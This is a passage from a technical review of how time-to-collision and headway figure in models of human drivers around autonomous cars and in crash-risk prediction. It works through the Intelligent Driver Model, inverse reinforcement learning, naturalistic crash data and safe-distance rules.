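Here $d_0$ is the minimum distance at a standstill, $T$ is the desired headway, $a$ is the driver's maximum acceleration and $b$ is the hardest braking the driver finds comfortable. The last term is zero at equal speeds and grows with the closing speed. The model then sets the driver's acceleration:

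$$\text{acceleration} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v_F}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right]$$

where $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. Dividing the desired gap by the actual gap shows where the two measures enter:

$$\frac{d^*}{d} = \frac{d_0}{d} + \frac{T}{\text{time headway}} + \frac{v_F}{2\sqrt{ab}}\cdot\frac{1}{\text{TTC}}$$

A short headway therefore makes the modelled driver slow down even when TTC is infinite, and a short TTC makes the driver brake harder. With a desired headway of 1 second, a minimum distance of 1 metre, $a$ = 5 m/s² and $b$ = 3 m/s², a driver at 30 m/s wants a gap of 31 metres at equal speeds and 70 metres when closing at 10 m/s. If an autonomous car merged 9 metres ahead at the same speed, this driver would drop back to restore the gap.

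The formula suits ordinary following better than sudden cut-ins. For the slow merge, with the human already at their preferred speed, the formula gives braking of about 60 m/s² with these numbers, which no car can achieve. A planner that used the model to predict a merge would have to cap the braking at a realistic value.

Even in ordinary following, drivers may not aim for a single exact headway. Fleming and colleagues recorded seven hours of everyday following by six drivers in busy urban areas, and found that each driver's gap varied widely even when both vehicles were at nearly constant speed. They cite Boer's argument that drivers attend to several tasks at once, and so accept any gap within a satisfactory range instead of aiming for the best one. Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald (2009), in *Determinants of Following Headway in Congested Traffic*, also describe drivers as inconsistent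 in choosing headway, and mention minor changes in motivation and aggression.

A reward could represent a satisfactory range by staying constant within it and decreasing outside it. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Lüneburg, Siebert found that headway affects a driver's experience only when it is shorter than a critical value, which was the same at different speeds. The 3-second cap gives $h$ a similar shape, but the cap applies to TTC, while Siebert's threshold was for headway.

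### Learning a reward from recorded driving

Simulator studies test one or two measures that the experimenter has chosen, but inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward that would best explain recorded driving, can weigh many at once. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) applies the most common version for drivers, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, to driving recorded on a busy stretch of US Highway 101.

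The researcher chooses features, numbers that describe a trajectory, such as its average speed or how hard the driver brakes. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of its features $f$, each multiplied by an unknown weight $\theta$. For each recorded scene, a computer generates other trajectories the driver could have taken. Huang and colleagues generated about 30 five-second trajectories per scene by combining different final speeds with staying in lane or moving one lane left or right.

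The softmax rule then turns these rewards into probabilities, as in Li and colleagues' model. The resulting distribution has the highest entropy of all those that give the same average features as the human driving, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

Finally, the computer adjusts the weights to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. For each weight, the direction of the adjustment comes from a simple difference:

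$$\text{adjustment} \;\propto\; f_{\text{human}} - \sum_i P(i)\, f_i$$

The first term is the feature's value in the human's trajectory, and the second is its average over the alternatives, weighted by their current probabilities. The computer adds up the differences between the two terms over all the scenes and repeats the adjustment until the averages match.

Suppose a driver faces the same choice four times. Braking has a risk of 0.2 and holding speed has a risk of 0.8. The driver brakes three times, so the average risk is 0.35. With a weight of zero on risk, the model treats both options as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. The weight must be negative to bring that down to the driver's average. The averages match at a weight of −1.83, when the model predicts braking 75% of the time.

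A feature's weight can be learned only from scenes where the feature differs between the alternatives. If none of the alternatives would bring TTC below 3 seconds, $h$ is 1 for all of them and contributes nothing to the difference between them, whatever its weight. Hours of uneventful car-following would therefore reveal almost nothing about how much a driver values $h$.

### What the learned rewards contain

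Huang and colleagues used headway instead of TTC. They measured the risk from the vehicle ahead as $e^{-\text{headway}}$, and did the same for the vehicle behind. This measure ranks the two merges in the opposite order from $h$, with a risk of 0.51 for the slow merge and 0.74 for the one at matched speeds. Their other features were speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), collisions, and the total braking that the driver's move would force on other vehicles.

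Most drivers cared about keeping the risk low in front and behind, but they varied more in how they weighted speed, comfort and inconvenience to others. For one driver who valued speed over comfort, the model gave a probability of nearly 75% to changing lanes to overtake, which the driver then did. For another who valued comfort, it gave an 88% probability to staying in lane.

Huang and colleagues' model penalizes collisions heavily, unlike Li and colleagues' reward. However, Huang and colleagues set the weight on collisions by hand, at −10, because this gave more accurate predictions than learning it from the data.

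For 100 drivers, Huang and colleagues measured the distance from the end of each recorded five-second trajectory to the closest of the model's three most probable predictions. The table gives the average distance in metres for scenes held back for testing.

| Version of the model | Separate weights for each driver | One set of weights for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| No weight on inconvenience to others | 2.20 | 3.41 |
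| Other vehicles don't react during learning | 2.15 | 3.17 |

Ignoring inconvenience to others made the predictions worse, which supports including something like social value orientation in a driver model. Letting the other vehicles react also improved predictions on the test scenes, though it slightly worsened the fit to the training scenes. If the other vehicles can't react, many realistic lane changes look like crashes, and the method learns that drivers avoid those lane changes to avoid crashing.

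The Intelligent Driver Model, combined with a standard lane-changing model, had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant speed gave an error of 4.99 metres. However, these two methods made only one prediction each, while the learned rewards were used to make three.

The advantage of separate weights is also less certain than it appears in the table. Each driver's recording lasted 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut it into 50 five-second clips, so neighbouring clips must overlap. They fitted the weights to 35 randomly chosen clips and tested them on the other 15, so they tested each driver's own weights largely on moments already used to fit them.

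For drivers changing lanes, the importance of a gap also seems to depend on how predictable the vehicle on the other side of it is. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, learned one reward with ordinary features and another that also accounted for how unpredictable the neighbouring vehicles were. They measured a vehicle's unpredictability by the recent error in a standard program's predictions of its position. In the second reward, an erratic vehicle counts as if it were closer than it is. Both rewards contain a feature that Samavi and colleagues call TTC, but it is really headway, because they divide the distance by the following vehicle's own speed.

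The second reward reduced the average error on 163 test lane changes by about 6%. The improvement was 8% to 14% on US Highway 101 but only 1% to 4% on Interstate 80, also in California. These gains are small given how much the errors varied between lane changes, but they suggest that drivers care more about a given headway when the neighbouring driver is weaving.

Drivers also seem to behave differently behind an autonomous vehicle. Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, used recordings from Waymo's autonomous cars to compare how people follow autonomous and human-driven vehicles. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each episode of following, and its parameters differed significantly between the two cases. They then used a neural network to learn the followers' rewards from their speed, gap and closing speed,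 and found that their preferences differed too. This network predicted the followers' paths more accurately than the Intelligent Driver Model and several other learned models.

People may be reacting to how autonomous cars drive more than to the fact that they are autonomous. Either way, when an autonomous car merges in front of a human driver, that driver has to follow it. Weights that describe how the driver follows other people may not describe how they will follow the autonomous car.

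### A model with slow reactions

A reward describes what a driver wants, but not how long the driver takes to notice a change and act on it. Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo include these delays in the active-inference model mentioned earlier (*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, 2025). Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise. A driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and avoid crashes, so a likely crash counts as a large surprise.

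The modelled driver perceives the leader only through the size and growth of its image, and can't detect growth below a threshold. The driver imagines many possible futures for the other vehicle and initially favours those where it obeys the rules of the road. Surprise builds up while the current plan looks bad, and the driver looks for a new plan only when it reaches a set level. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes another 0.2 seconds.

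In one simulation, two vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s with a headway of 1.5 seconds when the leader brakes hard. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to switch pedals, so the following vehicle starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

Across 896 such simulations, response times grew with the initial headway much as they do in people. The modelled driver also braked harder when TTC at the start of braking was shorter, as people do. The model's preferences are to avoid collisions, or at least reduce their severity, and to keep enough distance to stop. The relationship between braking and TTC follows from these preferences, although none of them is a weight on TTC.

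Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the build-up of surprise, the modelled driver reacted far too quickly. It avoided every crash at an intersection where another car turned into its path without stopping, although people in a simulator often crashed there. But when an oncoming car strayed partly into its lane, it braked so early that it stopped and could no longer steer out of the way.

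Removing the pedal delay made braking start 0.2 seconds earlier. Removing the looming threshold made braking start too early when the headway was long, because the threshold delays people in noticing that a distant vehicle ahead is slowing down. Removing it made little difference in the other two scenarios, where the danger came from the side.

The simulated driver's uncertainty about the other vehicle had a larger effect in those scenarios. Without that uncertainty, the simulated driver found an escape route sooner and, unlike people, avoided all the crashes. Removing the expectation that others obey the rules produced the overreacting variant described earlier. Limited planning also contributed to the crashes. When Schumann and colleagues let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, crashes with a car heading straight at it fell from 82% to 52%.

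Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to fit the first two scenarios. They kept the same parameters for the intersection, where the model's median reaction times were still generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. But the model assumes that other vehicles don't react to the driver, so it can't yet represent a merge in which the vehicles respond to each other.

### Is a fixed weight on time-to-collision fair?

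A fixed weight on TTC is a reasonable approximation for the few seconds when a driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead, but a poor one over a whole journey. Most of a highway journey is steady following, when people keep a headway that $h$ doesn't reward. Huang and colleagues defend fixed weights by arguing that a driver's preferences change little on a simple highway, but acknowledge that this may not hold in the real world.

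A planner could keep re-estimating the weights to follow these changes. But the estimate would describe the driver's current situation as much as their character, and could be wrong as soon as the situation changed, for instance when the autonomous car pulled in ahead. Adding a headway term to the reward would fix the problem more directly, and the Intelligent Driver Model already shows how headway and TTC can be combined.

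Neither change would account for slow reactions. In the slow merge, a human who brakes at once needs to slow at only 2.5 m/s² to avoid the car, but one who takes a second to respond has 10 metres left and needs 5 m/s². Even with this driver's exact weights, a planner that assumed an immediate response would predict a gentle slowdown where the driver has to brake hard.

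## How well does time-to-collision predict crashes?

People brake based on TTC at least some of the time, but a low TTC may still be a poor predictor of crashes. To test this, researchers need recordings of real crashes and, for comparison, of ordinary driving.

### Testing a measure against recorded crashes

Most of these recordings come from two American studies that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras, radar and other sensors. The 100-Car study recorded about 2 million miles of driving in the early 2000s. Near-crashes were 15 times as common as crashes, according to Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005). Its successor, SHRP2, ran from 2010 to 2013 with more than 3,300 vehicles. TRB's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* reports 1,541 crashes in about 35 million miles, or roughly one every 23,000 miles, even counting very minor contacts and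 cars that ran a wheel off the road.

According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, researchers searched for these events by running a dozen programs on 5.5 million trip files and checking the results by hand, because a million hours of video was too much to watch. The program that looked for hard braking had the highest share of valid finds. SHRP 2 also defines a near-crash as a situation that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so close calls that nobody noticed or reacted to may be missing from the data.

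To test TTC, researchers pick a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and treat any lower value as an alarm. They count a crash without an alarm as a miss and an alarm during safe driving as a false alarm. Recall is the share of dangerous events that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that come from dangerous events. Warning time is the time from the alarm to contact or, in a near-crash, to the closest approach.

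Raising the threshold gives earlier alarms and fewer misses, but more false alarms. Researchers often try every threshold and plot precision against recall. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect measure.

Because crashes are rare, a TTC threshold can have high recall but low precision. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers close in on the vehicle ahead a million times, and 10 of these encounters end in a crash. TTC falls below 1.5 seconds in 9 of the 10 crashes and in 1% of the safe encounters. A threshold of 1.5 seconds then has a recall of 90%. But 1% of the safe encounters is about 10,000, so only 9 of the roughly 10,009 encounters below the threshold end in a crash. Precision is less than 0.1%, although a low TTC is 90 times as common in crashes as in safe encounters.

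If a researcher tested the same threshold on 1,000 crashes and 1,000 safe encounters, it would produce 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. Published tests look much more like this second case, because researchers collect all the crashes they can find and add a similar number of safe moments. Their precision figures are useful for comparing measures, but not for estimating the chance that an alarm on the road will be followed by a crash.

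### Two verdicts on the same measure

Two studies tested plain TTC on the 100-Car recordings and arrived at almost the same threshold, but their results seem to contradict each other. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) found that a threshold of 4.2 seconds gave an alarm in 94% of 66 near-crashes, with no false alarms. *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 rear-end conflicts, all but one of them near-crashes. Catching all 28 of the most serious events required a threshold of 4.5 seconds, which also flagged 50 of the 57 milder ones. Precision was 0.36, compared with 0.33 if every event had been called serious.

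The studies differ in what they counted as safe. Jiao and colleagues used the first three seconds of the same recordings, keeping only events in which nobody braked hard in that time. Lu and colleagues compared serious near-crashes with milder ones, based on how hard and how suddenly the driver braked. TTC therefore seems good at separating a driver who is closing in fast from one who isn't, but poor at showing how serious a close call will be.

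The second test was also harsh, because Lu and colleagues allowed no misses. One serious event, in which two fast vehicles had almost the same speed, helped push the threshold above the 1.5 to 3 seconds that researchers commonly use. The five other measures in the study did no better than TTC, with precision between 0.34 and 0.36.

### Learning what normal spacing looks like

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026). They compared TTC and similar measures with their own generalised surrogate safety measure, which treats a gap as dangerous if it is much shorter than people normally leave in the same circumstances.

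A neural network first learns from ordinary driving, with no crashes in it, how the distance between vehicles depends on their speeds, directions and sizes. Some versions also take account of the weather, the light, the road surface and the last 2.5 seconds of movement. For any situation $X$, the network estimates the whole distribution of distances $S$ that drivers leave. The risk of the current distance $s$ then follows from

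$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \Pr(S > s \mid X)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of other drivers one would have to observe in the same situation to have an even chance of seeing at least one leave a shorter distance. If half of all drivers leave less, $n$ is 1. If only one in 1,000 does, $n$ is 693. The final score is the base-10 logarithm of $n$, which is 0 in the first case and 2.84 in the second. One version gave an alarm when $n$ passed 331, which happens when fewer than about one driver in 480 would leave a shorter distance.

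Unlike TTC, this score can be high when two vehicles have the same speed. The merge 9 metres ahead of a human driving at 30 m/s would score as risky if few drivers leave so little room at that speed.

Jiao and colleagues tested the measure on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes from SHRP2. They compared these with 3,777 safe periods, each a few seconds long, in which the same drivers were near other vehicles before the crash or near-crash began. The basic version used only the vehicles' current movements and was trained on lane changes that drones filmed on German highways. Even so, the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.90 on these American events, where random guessing would score about 0.41. Its median warning came 2.6 seconds ahead. People take 1 to 1.3 seconds to respond to an obstacle, so this would leave a typical driver about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds to brake.

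The table compares it with four older measures. Two-dimensional TTC extends TTC to sideways movement. Anticipated collision time is the shortest distance between two vehicles divided by how fast that distance is shrinking. Time advantage is the predicted time between the two vehicles passing the same spot. The emergency index is based on how hard somebody would have to brake or swerve.

| Measure | Area under precision–recall curve | Best precision with at least 90% recall | Median warning (seconds) |
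|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised surrogate safety measure | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.60 |
| Emergency index | 0.84 | 0.54 | 2.26 |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.82 | 0.80 | 2.78 |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.82 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Time advantage | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.73 |

TTC warned slightly earlier than the new measure but gave more false alarms when set to catch nearly everything. Judging by the precision figures, TTC gave false alarms in roughly 30% of safe periods, and the new measure in roughly 14%. Almost all ordinary driving is safe, so nearly every alarm on the road would be false at either rate.

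The gap between the measures also depends on the type of event. In the 1,787 rear-end events, TTC had a slightly larger area than a fuller version of the new measure (0.87 against 0.86) but slightly lower precision at 90% recall (0.91 against 0.93). Both gave a median warning of about 2.5 seconds. TTC, a simple division, therefore did about as well as a neural network at detecting danger from the vehicle ahead, which is the only danger the safety-consciousness term $h$ covers. In merging events, no TTC threshold caught 80% of the events, while the new measure reached that level with a precision of 0.83, but there were only 29 such events.

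The test's results are less certain for two reasons. About 96% of the events were near-crashes, so the test mostly measured how well each method predicts near-crashes rather than crashes. The SHRP2 records also don't identify the vehicle that caused the danger, so Jiao and colleagues identified it by a vote among the competing measures and dropped events without a clear winner. Most of the votes came from versions of their own measure, which may have biased the choice of events in its favour.

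### Is unusual the same as dangerous?

In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object to the idea behind the new measure, arguing that a rare situation can be harmless and a common one hazardous. If most drivers on a busy road tailgate, for instance, a dangerous gap is normal there. (Li, Zhong and colleagues are a different team from Xiao Li and colleagues, who designed the merging model.)

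In the 2024 study, Jiao and colleagues took the thresholds that had worked best on near-crashes and applied them to 13,364 lane changes on German highways. TTC flagged 85 conflicts and a forerunner of the generalised measure flagged 732, with only 67 in common. Nobody had labelled which lane changes were dangerous, so the 665 that only the forerunner flagged could be conflicts that TTC missed or gaps that were merely unusual.

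Li, Zhong and colleagues instead train a network on pairs of moments labeled only by which is more dangerous. It's easy to say that the danger was greater one second before impact than four seconds before, but often hard to say that a driver has a 3% chance of crashing. The network gives each moment a risk score, and the softmax rule turns two moments' scores into the chance that one is more dangerous than the other. Training adjusts the scores to match as many of the known orderings as possible.

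Some pairs compare a later moment with an earlier one from the same crash or near-crash. Others compare a moment from a conflict with one from ordinary driving. The rest compare a recorded moment with an altered copy that has, say, a shorter gap or a higher closing speed. A separate rule ties the score at impact to a fixed high value. The 100-Car recordings supplied 180 conflicts and 129 safe sequences, enough for about 10,000 pairs in each round of training.

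The table shows results for 100-Car events held back from the network's training and for SHRP2 crashes, none of which were in the training data. Precision is again the highest value with recall of at least 90%. Warning time is the longest average warning each measure could give while keeping precision at 90% or more.

| Measure | 100-Car precision | 100-Car warning (seconds) | SHRP2 precision | SHRP2 warning (seconds) |
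|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65% | 3.29 | 0% | 1.83 |
| Time advantage | 98% | 2.94 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Emergency index | 97% | 3.45 | 70% | 2.09 |
| Generalised surrogate safety measure | 97% | 3.49 | 94% | 2.63 |
| Learned from comparisons | 99% | 4.32 | 94% | 5.96 |

The zero for TTC presumably means that no threshold caught 90% of the SHRP2 crashes. TTC also scored zero when the target was 80%, although it had caught 80% of the 100-Car events with a precision of 99%. These results are much worse than in the test by Jiao and colleagues, where most events were near-crashes. Testing on near-crashes may make TTC look better at predicting crashes than it is, though the two tests also differed in how they chose safe periods and counted alarms.

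Learning from comparisons gave warnings three seconds earlier than the generalised measure on SHRP2, but they were no more precise. The extra time may come partly from the training, which teaches the network to rank any moment of a conflict above any moment of ordinary driving. A network that learned this well would give an alarm near the start of each recording. Unusual driving isn't necessarily dangerous, but that distinction made no difference to precision on these crashes.

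### From near misses to a number of crashes

These tests show whether a measure can pick out dangerous events, but not how many crashes to expect on a road. For that, researchers often use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any in the data will happen.

The usual procedure is to divide the recordings into blocks of time, take the lowest TTC in each block and fit a curve to these values. The researcher then extends the curve down to a TTC of zero, which is a crash. If $\mu$ is the typical lowest value, $\sigma$ is the spread and $\xi$ is the shape of the curve's tail, then

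$$P(\text{crash in a block}) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right]$$

Multiplying by the number of blocks gives the expected number of crashes.

The predicted crash rate depends heavily on the shape $\xi$. With a typical lowest TTC of 4 seconds and a spread of 0.8, it is one crash in 150 blocks when $\xi$ is close to 0, one in about 1,000 when $\xi$ is −0.1, and zero when $\xi$ is −0.2. Yet how often TTC drops below 2 seconds differs by less than a factor of three across these shapes, so a modest set of near misses might not be enough to choose between them.

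Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, applied the method to Waymo's recordings from city roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, using 20-second blocks. They let the curve vary between places and with the vehicles' speeds and braking, which improved a standard measure of model fit by 6% to 11%. But the data were near misses, so a better fit doesn't confirm that the estimated number of crashes is right.

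In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) also criticize extreme value theory in general because its assumptions about the tail are strong and hard to verify. They argue that researchers agree on the danger only when TTC is very low, and that a TTC between about 1 and 2.5 seconds has no agreed meaning. Many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely. They think measures like TTC can rank encounters by severity but can't give the absolute risk of a crash. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that even the ranking is rough.

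Part of the disagreement comes from using one threshold for different purposes. A warning has to leave time to brake, which favours a high threshold, but an engineer who wants to count only serious conflicts needs a low one. The danger at a given TTC also depends on the setting. Jiao and colleagues point out that a TTC of 3 seconds could be dangerous at highway speed but unremarkable for a driver slowing down towards a city intersection, or for two drivers cooperating in a lane change.

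### A straight line from 0.2 to 3 seconds

In the merging model, $h$ rises in a straight line with TTC up to a cap, and more than half of that rise, from 0.29 to 0.82, happens between 1 and 2.5 seconds. Most of the differences in $h$ that a modelled driver responds to therefore come from differences in TTC whose meaning for crash risk is disputed. The thresholds of 4.2 and 4.5 seconds from the 100-Car tests are both above the cap, so alarms set at those thresholds would go off in encounters where $h$ is at its maximum.

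$h$ also can't serve as the probability of avoiding a crash. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, $h$ is 0.46, which would imply a 54% chance of a crash. The chance is far lower than that. In the invented example, fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds ended in a crash.

Precision and recall depend only on the order in which a measure ranks events, so better results for TTC in tests of crash prediction wouldn't support the straight line either. An alarm set at a TTC of 1.5 seconds would go off for the same events if it were set at an $h$ of 0.46 or an $h^2$ of 0.21. Replacing $h$ with $h^2$ would therefore leave precision and recall unchanged at every TTC threshold below 3 seconds.

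Squaring $h$ would change the driver model, though, because the model adds $h$ to progress and effort. At a TTC of 1.6 seconds, $h$ is 0.5 and $h^2$ is 0.25. For a driver with equal weights, that difference matters as much as a quarter of the full progress scale. Whether squaring makes the model better or worse depends on how much progress real drivers will give up for a longer TTC, which can't be learned from crash records.

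## Which dangers does time-to-collision with the leading vehicle miss?

TTC assumes that neither vehicle will change speed or path, and in the merging model $h$ covers only the vehicle directly ahead in the same lane. This misses some ordinary dangers of highway driving, such as following too closely at a steady speed or being hit by a car that drifts in from the side.

### When the leader brakes

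Suppose an autonomous car has merged 9 metres ahead of a human driver, and both are travelling at 30 m/s. TTC is infinite, so $h$ is 1. Then the autonomous car has to brake at 6 m/s², the hardest braking in Li and colleagues' model. The human brakes equally hard after a one-second reaction time.

During that second, the closing speed after $t$ seconds is $6t$ and the gap is $9 - 3t^2$, so

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{9 - 3t^2}{6t}$$

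For the first 0.46 seconds, TTC stays above 3 seconds and $h$ stays at 1. By the time the human brakes, the gap is 6 metres and the closing speed is 6 m/s. Both vehicles then slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 6 m/s and they collide one second later.

| Time since the leader braked (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
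| 0.25 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |

Hutchinson (2008), in *Tailgating*, gives a short proof of how much room the human needed. Measure positions from the leader's rear bumper at the moment it starts to brake, and let $s$ be the distance each vehicle needs to stop. The leader's bumper comes to rest at $s$. The follower starts a gap $d$ further back, covers $v t_R$ during the reaction time $t_R$, and then needs the same distance $s$ to stop. To avoid a crash, it must come to rest no further forward than the leader's bumper:

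$$-d + v t_R + s \le s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d}{v} \ge t_R$$

The left side of the second inequality is the headway. If both vehicles have the same speed and brake equally hard, the headway must be at least as long as the reaction time, however good the brakes are. The human driver in the example had a headway of 0.3 seconds but needed one second, or 30 metres.

If the follower can brake at only $b_F$ and the leader brakes at $b_L$, the required gap becomes

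$$d \ge v t_R + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_F} - \frac{1}{b_L}\right)$$

With a leader braking at 8 m/s² and a follower at 6, the human would need 49 metres, a headway of 1.6 seconds.

One repair keeps the idea of TTC but takes account of the leader's braking. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) lists a measure called potential time-to-collision, which assumes that the follower holds its speed while the leader goes on braking at its current rate $b$. As long as the leader is still moving at contact, it equals

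$$\frac{\sqrt{\Delta v^2 + 2bd} - \Delta v}{b}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed. In the example, it drops from infinity to 1.7 seconds as soon as the leader brakes, when ordinary TTC is still infinite. But it gives no warning before then. It also needs the leader's acceleration, which a vehicle behind usually has to estimate from changes in speed. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, smoothing the noise out of such an estimate delayed it by about a quarter of a second.

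Li and colleagues' driver model partly fills this gap, because the leader brakes in some of the trajectories that the modelled driver averages over. But the driver weights them all equally, so its caution depends on how many of them include braking rather than on how often people brake.

### Potential and actual danger

Vogel compared headway and TTC as safety indicators in 2003. As Dikilitaş and Sayar (2026) summarise the result in *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras*, a short headway indicates potential danger even when TTC is undefined, while a low TTC indicates that a conflict is approaching. The 9-metre merge is potentially dangerous from the start and becomes actually dangerous when the leader brakes.

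TTC is never shorter than headway unless the leader is reversing. A long headway therefore rules out a low TTC, while a short headway can occur with almost any TTC. According to Mamdoohi and colleagues, Vogel concluded that the two measures are independent, but that can't be true across their whole range.

The Iranian freeway data fit this pattern. Mamdoohi and colleagues counted 277 cases as unsafe by headway, but 260 of them were safe by TTC, mostly because the follower was no faster than the leader. Of the 21 cases that were unsafe by TTC, 17 also had a short headway. The other four probably had longer headways because the researchers timed vehicles from front to front at a fixed point, so the headway behind a long, slow truck could be long even when the gap was short. If they had divided the gap by the follower's speed instead, all 21 headways would have been below 1.5 seconds.

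Most short headways don't lead to a crash. Hutchinson collected earlier measurements of the gaps people leave, including a median of about 1 second on a British motorway and a most common value of 0.5 seconds on a French one. When researchers in Israel asked drivers to choose the smallest gap they considered safe, the median was 0.7 seconds. Drivers commonly take 2 or 3 seconds to make a decision, so by the equal-braking rule many of them would crash if the leader made an emergency stop. But leaders seldom make emergency stops, and drivers often see trouble further up the road. Among 27 rear-end crashes that investigators in Adelaide had studied in depth, Hutchinson classed 2 as partially tailgating and 4 as minimally tailgating, and inattention was a more frequent cause.

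Traffic law nevertheless tends to regulate headway. Vogel listed limits, some recommended and some enforced, from 0.9 seconds in Germany to 3 seconds in rural Sweden. Another common rule is that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h, which amounts to a headway of 1.8 seconds, or 54 metres at 30 m/s. Dikilitaş and Sayar used a street camera to check 5,939 vehicles for violations of this rule, but too few vehicles had a low TTC for them to assess a TTC limit.

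### A safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017 as a set of rules for autonomous vehicles, converts potential danger into a minimum gap. It asks how much room the follower would need if the leader braked as hard as possible and the follower responded badly. During the response time $\rho$, the follower might even accelerate at a rate $a$. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, while the leader brakes at up to $b_{\max}$:

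$$d_{\min} = v_F\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. With equal speeds, equal braking and no acceleration, the formula reduces to Hutchinson's condition.

For two vehicles at 30 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 6 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 60 metres, or a headway of 2 seconds. The 9-metre gap in the merge is far shorter than this, although its TTC is infinite.

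The formula's weakness is that it depends on worst-case assumptions. If we assume the follower brakes at only 4 m/s², the minimum distance rises from 60 to 103 metres. A test by Mamdoohi and colleagues suggests that drivers would constantly break such a rule. They applied a similar rule, called the stopping distance index, with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking of 3.4 m/s² for both vehicles. It flagged 1,254 of the 6,656 cases, including every case that was unsafe by headway or TTC. But 955 of the flagged cases were safe by every measure not based on the index. Mamdoohi and colleagues suspect that measures which flag so many cases are only weakly related to crashes, because drivers can usually avoid a crash in some other way.

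A minimum gap of this kind is a reasonable limit for an autonomous car's own driving, but it would poorly describe the human driver behind that car. A modelled driver who required a 60-metre gap would brake constantly in busy traffic, where real drivers accept a headway of about one second.

### Equal times, unequal closing speeds

A driver can have a TTC of 2 seconds while closing at 2 m/s with 4 metres to go, or at 20 m/s with 40 metres to go. $h$ is 0.64 in both cases. Required deceleration, also called the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, separates them. It is the constant braking that would just bring the follower down to the leader's speed before contact:

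$$\text{required deceleration} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2d} = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

The slower approach requires a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², which a driver could achieve by easing off the accelerator. The faster one requires 5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. If the driver takes $t_R$ seconds to react, TTC in the formula becomes TTC − $t_R$, so a reaction time of 1 second doubles both figures.

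The delay matters most when a fast driver comes upon a stopped queue. At 30 m/s and a distance of 93 metres, TTC is 3.1 seconds, so $h$ is at its maximum of 1. But a driver who takes one second to react would then need to brake at 7.1 m/s² to stop in time, and the model's limit is 6. The score for this moment would still be perfect, and only the later parts of the modelled driver's six-second plan would include the crash.

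In ordinary following, TTC and required deceleration mostly agree. Of the 19 cases Mamdoohi and colleagues found with a required deceleration above 3.4 m/s², 15 also had a TTC below 1.5 seconds. Required deceleration shares TTC's main weakness, because it is zero when the vehicles have the same speed, however close they are.

UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, uses the same physics to set a TTC limit that grows with closing speed. Its original version, in force since January 2021, covers speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments adopted in 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h. In the original version, the system must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if, when the vehicle enters the lane,

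$$\text{TTC} > \frac{\Delta v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

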